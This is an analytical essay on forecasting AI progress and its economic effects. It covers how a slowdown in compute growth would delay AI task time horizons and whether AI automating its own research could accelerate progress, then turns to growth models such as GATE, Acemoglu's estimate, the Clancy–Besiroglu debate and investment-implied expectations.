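In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, experiments use compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Algorithms can then improve at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing. If training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute, and growth rates are logarithmic (so that twofold growth is half of fourfold growth), the result is

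*growth in time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth in compute*

Here *s* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when compute for experiments rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *r*. Doubling training compute alone would therefore lengthen the time horizon by about 37%, while doubling all research compute would eventually lengthen it by about 85%. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

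To check that *s* stays constant, they used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but share the same methods. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test. The line flattened a little at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same data, which made some of them less compute-efficient than others. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

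The check supports the model's account of what more compute does when methods stay the same, but not its assumption that methods would stop improving without more compute. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, but they would also have done so if algorithms had improved at a constant rate independent of compute. In that case, using the paper's estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by about a quarter instead of a half.

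### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which implies growth near the historical rate until about 2028 and much slower growth after that.

| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (from 2029 to 2033) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

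Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed. If *s* declines as compute grows, as the flattening line may indicate, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. Counting human researchers as a second input makes little difference, since halving compute growth still reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

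The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland put the doubling time at only four to four and a half months. The best models of mid-2025 were about six doublings away from one-month tasks. Those doublings would take until early 2029 at seven months each, but only until the second half of 2027 at four months each. That is before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would no longer delay this milestone by four years. It would instead delay tasks that take a person many months or years.

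The faster pace is also a problem for the model. If growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four requires compute growth to rise from roughly fourfold to more than tenfold a year. OpenAI's stock of chips only about quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. Developers may have put more of their compute into research, and reinforcement learning may have given a one-time boost. Whatever the explanation, something other than total compute seems to have contributed, so growth in the time horizon is less likely to slow in strict proportion to growth in compute.

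### AI that does AI research

People with early timelines care most about the possibility that AI could do the research itself, and that algorithms could then improve faster while hardware stood still. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give the basic argument that it could in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI grows hundreds of times faster. Once the two are of similar size, total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has.

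Better algorithms let the same chips do the work of more or better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Tom Davidson has modelled this in several papers since 2023, including one with Daniel Eth. The main parameter is the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The return is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

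If AI does all the research, hardware is fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, then with a return of *r*, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes three months, which is an invented figure.

| Return to research | Each doubling takes | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 13 years |
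| 1 | The same time | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% less time than the last | 13 months |

Published estimates of the return to research effort fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson pointed out that these estimates assume algorithmic progress of threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, as Ho guesses, the same research effort produced about twice as many orders of magnitude of progress, so the return is about twice as high. But if part of the progress came from larger training runs rather than research, the return is lower. On balance, Ho thinks runaway progress is less likely than he used to believe, though he still gives about a 15% chance of something like five orders of magnitude of progress in a year.

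### Whether experiments would hold it back

AI systems that do research can think faster than people, but they still have to wait for training runs. If a project takes six weeks of planning and coding and four weeks of experiments, AI that did the planning and coding instantly would finish it in four weeks instead of ten, 2.5 times as fast. Even smarter AI would save no more time unless it needed fewer or smaller experiments. Experiments also use most of developers' research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

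Erdil relies heavily on this objection. He adds that a researcher's job is messier than writing code, so automating it may not be much easier than automating remote work in general, and that many important methods work only at large scale. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He also said that this would be about as likely as not if his arguments failed. Together, these estimates imply that he was roughly 80% confident in his arguments, which is high given that he called them "not very strong".

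The best attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was inconclusive. AI could also get around the limit by choosing experiments better, looking for methods that small runs can test, or building better training data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods may work best at large scale because developers were scaling up and looked for whatever worked there. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that don't depend on larger scale.

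### What developers report

AI's share of the work has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff copied snippets of code out of chatbots until 2025, and that agents have written whole files since then. According to Anthropic figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

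Lines of code and spending on AI measure how much developers use it, but progress in research may be much slower. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an outside check based on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Contributors merged very demanding pieces of work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. That is about a fourfold increase, but from a low base and in only one project.

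Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. That would be surprising if AI had made research as a whole four times as productive, so either the staff's estimate is too high or something else, such as compute for experiments, is holding the company back. Outsiders can check little of this. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged the company's conclusion poorly supported, because the staff survey was small and loosely worded and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI can do all the research. METR assessed Anthropic's research again in October, but Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

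Independent tests suggest that AI agents working alone still add little to research that people have already pushed far. In one public contest, people had sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to continue from an advanced point, and the models made only small gains (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*). *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches but leaves the rest for people to pick.

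### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In the most careful calculation so far, Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Algorithms have to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown threefold a year, the return to research is 1. In that case, the feedback sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

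They estimated how much each point has added by spreading the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger.

The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have improved. With sixfold progress a year and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 9%, and with tenfold progress it falls to 7%, below the measured gain. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every case. The threshold may also be higher than 15% if research effort is growing much faster than threefold and algorithmic progress hasn't sped up as much, because each unit of effort then produces less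 progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say that the calculation is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also studied the opposite case, in which compute limits research, as lead author of the compute-slowdown paper. Forecasters in a 2025 METR study thought a large acceleration was unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029.

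Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief or narrow. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress could also concentrate on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and leave out abilities that matter more to the rest of the economy. If the feedback stays below the threshold, it softens a compute slowdown for a while but can't replace growth in compute indefinitely.

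### The slowdown would show late

AI progress would probably not slow as soon as compute growth did. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Developers take time to learn how to use much larger clusters, find the data for them and avoid failed runs, so they would continue to get more out of their latest hardware after purchases levelled off. Researchers would also have useful experiments left to run on existing chips. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

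In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute growth within months, though they acknowledge that some delay is unavoidable in reality. Adding two or three years of lag would delay the start of the slowdown in time horizons, so more of their milestones would arrive before it.

If algorithmic progress in the worked example holds steady for three years after compute growth slows, then slows too, the annual chance falls in two steps, one at each slowdown. The ten-year probability is then about 61%, halfway between the example's two totals. Steady algorithmic progress in 2029 or 2030 would therefore not prove that algorithms have replaced growth in compute.

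## From capable AI to faster economic growth

Better AI adds to economic output only when people use it. How much growth results depends mostly on what share of the economy's work AI takes over, and how fast.

### Labor that money can buy

An economy can use part of its output to make more machines, but not to make more workers. If the number of machines doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output less than doubles, because there are fewer people to run each machine. If AI and robots could do what people do, companies could buy labor as they buy machines, and labor would become what economists call an accumulable input.

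Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that this change alone could raise growth to 30% a year or more. One version of their argument relies on new ideas. Doubling all the workers, machines and buildings should about double output, since a second copy of every workplace would produce as much as the first. It would also double the number of researchers, and every firm can use a new idea without using it up. Output therefore more than doubles, so the next round of investment is bigger still. Growth keeps accelerating as long as

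*returns to physical inputs + returns to research > 1*

The first term is the percentage by which output rises when all physical inputs rise by 1%, and the second is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Estimates for the United States put the second at about 0.32. If the first is 1, doubling both physical inputs and research effort eventually multiplies output by about 2.5. The argument still holds if the first is as low as 0.68, which allows for some shortage of inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land.

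Their other version does without new ideas and asks only what a digital worker costs. If *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, growth exceeds 30% a year when

*cost per digital worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)*

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware matching the human brain's computing speed costs about $15,000, based on 2023 prices and a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its output, as many do, could grow explosively. The saving required roughly doubles if chips wear out within a few years. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, the hardware costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow explosively, though cheaper hardware would reduce the saving required over time.

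These costs do not include robot bodies. In Epoch AI's 2025 conversation, Sevilla and Edelman discussed humanoid robots that cost between $100,000 and $1 million and were still worse than people at most work. Adding a $100,000 robot to the cost of each digital worker would raise the required saving rate from 20% to 83%. With a $25,000 robot, the rate would be about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. For physical work, this version of the argument therefore depends on much cheaper robots.

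### When people still do some of the work

AI might never be able to do every task. If so, the tasks it can't do will limit the gains from automating the rest, which economists call a bottleneck or a Baumol effect. For example, a construction company with unlimited free designs but the same number of builders can't put up many more houses.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much output could still grow. They assume that AI supplies practically unlimited work on the tasks it can do, and that all the workers it replaces move to the remaining ones. Then

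*output multiple = (share of tasks left to people)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)*

The number ρ (rho) is negative and measures how well plenty in one task makes up for scarcity in another. The further below zero it is, the worse the bottleneck. Studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers imply values between about −1.2 and −0.14, but nobody has measured ρ for AI. The table applies the formula. Its growth rates assume ρ = −1 and are in addition to ordinary growth.

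| Tasks automated | Output multiple (ρ = −2) | Output multiple (ρ = −1) | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 75% | 8 | 16 | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 58% | 17% |

Output could rise 16-fold even if people still do a quarter of tasks. Whether that counts as explosive growth depends on whether the rise takes ten years or thirty.

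The assumption of unlimited AI work is generous. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, one H100 chip can do about as much computation as 1.6 human brains. The chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so they could run about 32 million digital workers, a fifth as many as the US labor force. These workers wouldn't need sleep, and the stock of chips is growing fast. But if chip supply slowed before AI could do most jobs, there might be too few digital workers to produce the multiples in the table.

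The formula also implies that the gains come late. Suppose that AI takes over a further 1% of today's tasks every year and ρ is −1. That adds 2 percentage points to annual growth in the first year, 4 when half the tasks remain, and 20 when a tenth remain, because the same 1% is a growing share of the tasks that still limit output. An economy could therefore automate most of its tasks before its growth rate looked unusual.

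Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. One is that land or energy might run out, but they calculate that the world could build on about a hundred times as much land and use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now, which leaves room for explosive growth if the transition takes 20 years or less. Another is regulation, but they think governments would find AI harder to hold back than nuclear power because the gains are so much larger. They point to Britain, which banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop either. They judge each of these objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth on its own, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

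### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts automation, growth and investment into one simulation of the world economy. It runs as a loop:

1. Part of the world's output goes into AI, as spending on chips and on research into better hardware and software. Buying chips very quickly makes them more expensive.
2. The result is a stock of effective compute, which the model divides between training AI and running it.
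3. Training determines the share of tasks AI can do. According to Epoch AI's documentation, that share stays flat below a certain amount of compute and then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, until AI can do everything.
4. Running AI determines how many digital workers there are for each of those tasks.
5. Human and digital workers, together with ordinary capital, produce the next year's output, and more of it can go into AI.

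A single imaginary planner makes all investment decisions to maximize the average household's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% a year once it can do 50–70%. They then add three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks are automated never move to other tasks. With all three obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

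Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. Its standard settings give 23% growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The two obstacles that affect investment lower this only to about 15% of output. They offer several explanations for why actual investment is lower, such as fear of future taxes and regulation, but can't say which matters most. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

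Edelman's objection that real investors expand based on current revenue is a simpler explanation for the gap. The five largest American investors in AI infrastructure spent $381 billion in 2025, about a sixty-fifth of the planner's figure but only about twice what her rule of ten times revenue would give for OpenAI alone. A planner who knows that full automation would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year can bet everything on it. A company would go bankrupt if it made the same bet and was wrong.

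If she is right, economic change would be much slower than GATE predicts. Automating 30% of tasks raises output to a new level, and growth exceeds 20% a year only if the economy reaches that level within a few years. In the model, that requires investment on a scale that nobody is attempting. GATE is more useful for showing that partial automation can matter a great deal than for predicting when it will happen. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed it, calls some of its assumptions about costs controversial but values it as a starting point for argument.

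Some critics say it leaves out the time firms take to adopt new technology and the difficulty of building robots. Others say it is too cautious because it doesn't account for the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself on existing chips.

### How Acemoglu gets 0.7%

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% over ten years to total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labor and capital. Output would rise somewhat more because firms invest when productivity improves, but Potlogea and Ho report that he expects a total increase of less than 2%.

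For small changes, the gain in productivity is roughly

*share of tasks affected × share of cost saved on each*

If AI makes 5% of tasks 14% cheaper over ten years, productivity rises by 0.7%, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu's inputs are close to these. Automating 50% of tasks instead of 5% makes the gain ten times larger, and doing it in five years instead of ten doubles the yearly effect. If AI also does the work almost for free, the gain is about seven times larger again. Together, these changes raise productivity growth to roughly 10% a year, before any reinvestment.

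The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much work AI will take over and how soon, and only partly about economics. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate for AI that helps with a modest set of tasks and improves little, but it is almost no use for predicting what would happen if AI learned to do half of all jobs. GATE provides little evidence about whether AI will reach that point. Which figure to use for 2035 depends on the forecasts of AI's abilities.

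### "A billion little bottlenecks"

The economist Matt Clancy accepts that AI may become very capable but doubts that growth will explode. In a 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection*, he and Besiroglu estimated the chance that growth would reach at least ten times the rate of the past century, or roughly 20% a year, for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

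Clancy's main evidence is that American growth stayed near 2% a year in the twentieth century, even as machines took over work on docks, on assembly lines and in arithmetic. The workers they replaced moved to other tasks. He explains this with a model in which inventing anything requires completing every task on a long list. If machines take over half the tasks and the freed workers help with the rest, progress goes twice as fast. But if each year machines take over only 1% of the tasks and inventions become 1% harder to make, the two effects cancel and growth stays the same. Growth speeds up only if machines take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

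Besiroglu agreed with that conclusion but expected AI to do one or the other. Earlier machines each did a narrow job, and engineers had to redesign workplaces around them. An AI that can do whatever a person can would fit into existing workplaces and take over many tasks at once. Companies can also expand computing power far faster than a country can train engineers. Once developers have enough compute to automate the first 20% of tasks, he expected them to have enough for 90% within a few decades.

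Clancy replied that many small obstacles would slow this down. Robots may lag behind software. AI might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because the data accumulates only that fast. Crops take time to grow, and diseases to progress. Doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licenses, and voters may insist on human judges. Some work, like advertising against a rival, only cancels out the rival's work. He doesn't think any one obstacle would be enough, but he expects them to add up, while the output of the sectors that AI does transform becomes so cheap that it makes up little of the total economy.

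Besiroglu answered the points he thought strongest. He argued that instead of waiting for one rocket test before planning the next, researchers could launch dozens of designs at once. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some with simulations. He considered a resource a real limit only if it is vital, has no substitute, and can't be increased tenfold even with great effort. On regulation, he argued that the potential gains would give governments and companies strong reasons to remove rules that stood in the way.

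Clancy found several of these replies speculative, which is fair, though his own list also consists of guesses about what will prove hard. His historical argument is stronger, but it is based on machines that each did one thing. It would apply to AI if its abilities spread unevenly, a few tasks at a time, as they have so far. At the end, Besiroglu said that any probability between 25% and 75% was a fair reading of the evidence. The top of Clancy's range is just below 25%.

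The main question in the debate is the pace of automation, which depends on compute. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the largest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation was about ten orders of magnitude of compute. If tasks are spread evenly over that gap, each fast year in the earlier worked example, which covers 1.18 orders of magnitude, would bring another 12% of tasks within AI's reach. After compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow, each year would bring only 2.5%. Slow growth in compute is therefore a reason to expect slower economic growth as well as a later date. Clancy's steady pattern is also more likely to hold after the slowdown than before it.

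### From 30% of work to 10% growth

Sevilla's rule of thumb is that each 1% of tasks automated in a year adds one point of growth. This doesn't quite fit his suggestion, in the same Epoch AI conversation, that automating all fully remote work over a decade might raise growth to as much as 10% a year. Fully remote work takes up about 30% of working time, so AI would automate about 3% of work each year, which adds about three points under his rule. Together with ordinary growth of 2%, that makes about 5%, so the other five points would have to come from something else.

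Part of the difference comes from the rule itself. It is close to what Clancy's model gives when workers leave 3% of the tasks and spread out over the rest, so that each remaining task gets about 3% more labor. The result doesn't depend on how much work AI does on the tasks it takes over. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also counts the benefit of having more of that work. A firm with a hundred times as much legal advice or software gets some benefit even if its builders are no faster. The formula gives additional growth of 5.5% a year for ρ = −2, 7.4% for ρ = −1 and 9.5% for ρ = −0.65, the value GATE uses. The 7.4% figure plus ordinary growth is close to Sevilla's 10%.

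This would require AI to do all of that work for very little money and at a scale no human workforce could match. Nearly a third of working time would also have to shift within ten years to jobs that require people to be present, such as nursing and construction. If many of the displaced workers stayed unemployed instead, output would rise much less.

Faster research could supply some of the rest. One speaker suggested that a thousand times as many researchers might advance some fields by a decade in a single year, but then lowered this to perhaps three years on average. Sevilla and Edelman broadly agreed that a world of people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann might progress about twice as fast as ours. If that doubled the growth from new technology, it would add perhaps another two percentage points.

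Physical work offers much more room, since it takes up most of the other 70%. AI could guide untrained people through skilled manual jobs, with instructions on a phone or headset. Sevilla thought this might raise robot production by only half, mainly because the new workers would still need machines. Robots could also do the work themselves. At $100,000 each, 100 million of them would cost $10 trillion. In the speakers' scenario, the number of robots reaches 100 million around 2038, about three years after the first 10,000, so robots would contribute little to growth in 2035.

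Growth of 10% in 2035 is possible without them, but only if AI can do all remote work long before then, firms use it almost everywhere, and workers quickly find other jobs. So 10% looks more like the top of the range for remote work than the middle. Growth of around 5% requires only the first of the two effects.

### What investors seem to expect

Companies' investment may reveal what they expect from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that companies expect at least to break even on their spending, and calculate how much more productive AI would have to become for that to happen.

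Wachter and Wachter start with 2022, before the boom, when Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion. If AI equipment lasts four years, that was just enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. They then add up actual and expected investment from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. After allowing for equipment that wears out, they find that the spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of 2.7.

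The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy, so this adds 5.4% to total output by 2030. That gain is spread over seven years but is still several times Acemoglu's estimate. They then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Added output by 2030 | Added growth per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
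| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3% | 39% |

After 2030 the yearly chance of a jump falls to 4%. Wachter and Wachter get this figure from share prices, which they take to imply that dividends will grow by about 7% a year in the long run.

Only the first row comes from the investment data. The 50% chances are an assumption, chosen to represent as much uncertainty as possible, and they account for most of the growth in the other two rows. Because the 50% is assumed, the drop to 4% after 2030 is not independent evidence for the front-loaded forecasts discussed earlier, though it resembles them. The 4% is also rough, because it is calculated as if AI caused all the growth that investors expect from the whole stock market.

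Even the first row shows what managers believe, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the optical fiber that companies laid in the late 1990s and then couldn't fill with traffic. Companies in a race may also each invest as if they will win, and together build more than the market can pay for. When Wachter and Wachter assume each company expects to be the only survivor, the implied jump in productivity still ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But this check can't detect a mistake that all five companies share. Also, about $1.1 trillion of the total is investment expected in 2027, for which none of the companies had given official figures.

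The estimate is evidence against the view that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. If that view is right, some of the world's largest companies are overinvesting enormously, as railway and telecommunications companies did in the past. The estimate is much weaker evidence for 10% or 30% growth, because current spending makes sense even if growth reaches neither rate.

### Effects up to late 2026

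AI use among firms is growing slowly. The share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of firms would be using it in about 2031. Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

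Software should show the effects early, since programmers adopted AI before most other workers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This is roughly what Clancy would expect, because when code takes less work to write, testing it, deciding what to build and finding users take up a larger share of the effort. It's also possible that the extra releases weren't very useful, or that users take longer to find new software than developers take to write it.

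*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Firms may be giving AI the simpler tasks they used to give beginners. If these young people move into work that AI can't do, they help relieve the bottlenecks, but if they remain out of work, their lost output offsets part of what AI adds to growth.

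So far, AI's clearest effect on national output has come from building it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American output in the year to the end of 2025. That contribution comes from construction and equipment, so it would have been the same if nobody had used the data centers. Excluding AI investment, growth was about 1.8%. At that rate, productivity (output per hour worked) could have surged only if people had worked far fewer hours.

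None of this is strong evidence against 10% growth in 2035. Sevilla and Edelman expected growth to reach only 4% by 2030, and if the largest gains come when the last tasks are automated, growth will look ordinary in the early years whether or not it later becomes explosive. The figures count more heavily against forecasts of rapid growth from present systems. For GATE's forecast under its standard settings to come true, for instance, growth would have to rise roughly tenfold by 2027.

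They are also evidence about delays. Edelman expected new AI features to spread within a year or two, or even months, because hundreds of millions of people already have the apps. That seems right for individuals, but firms' earnings and finished software have responded much more slowly. If the effects of more capable AI are similarly delayed, a forecaster who expects AI to be able to do all cognitive work in 2034 or 2035 should expect the fastest growth some years later. Much more capable AI might shorten the delay by taking over the testing and reorganizing, but measurements from 2026 can't settle whether it would.
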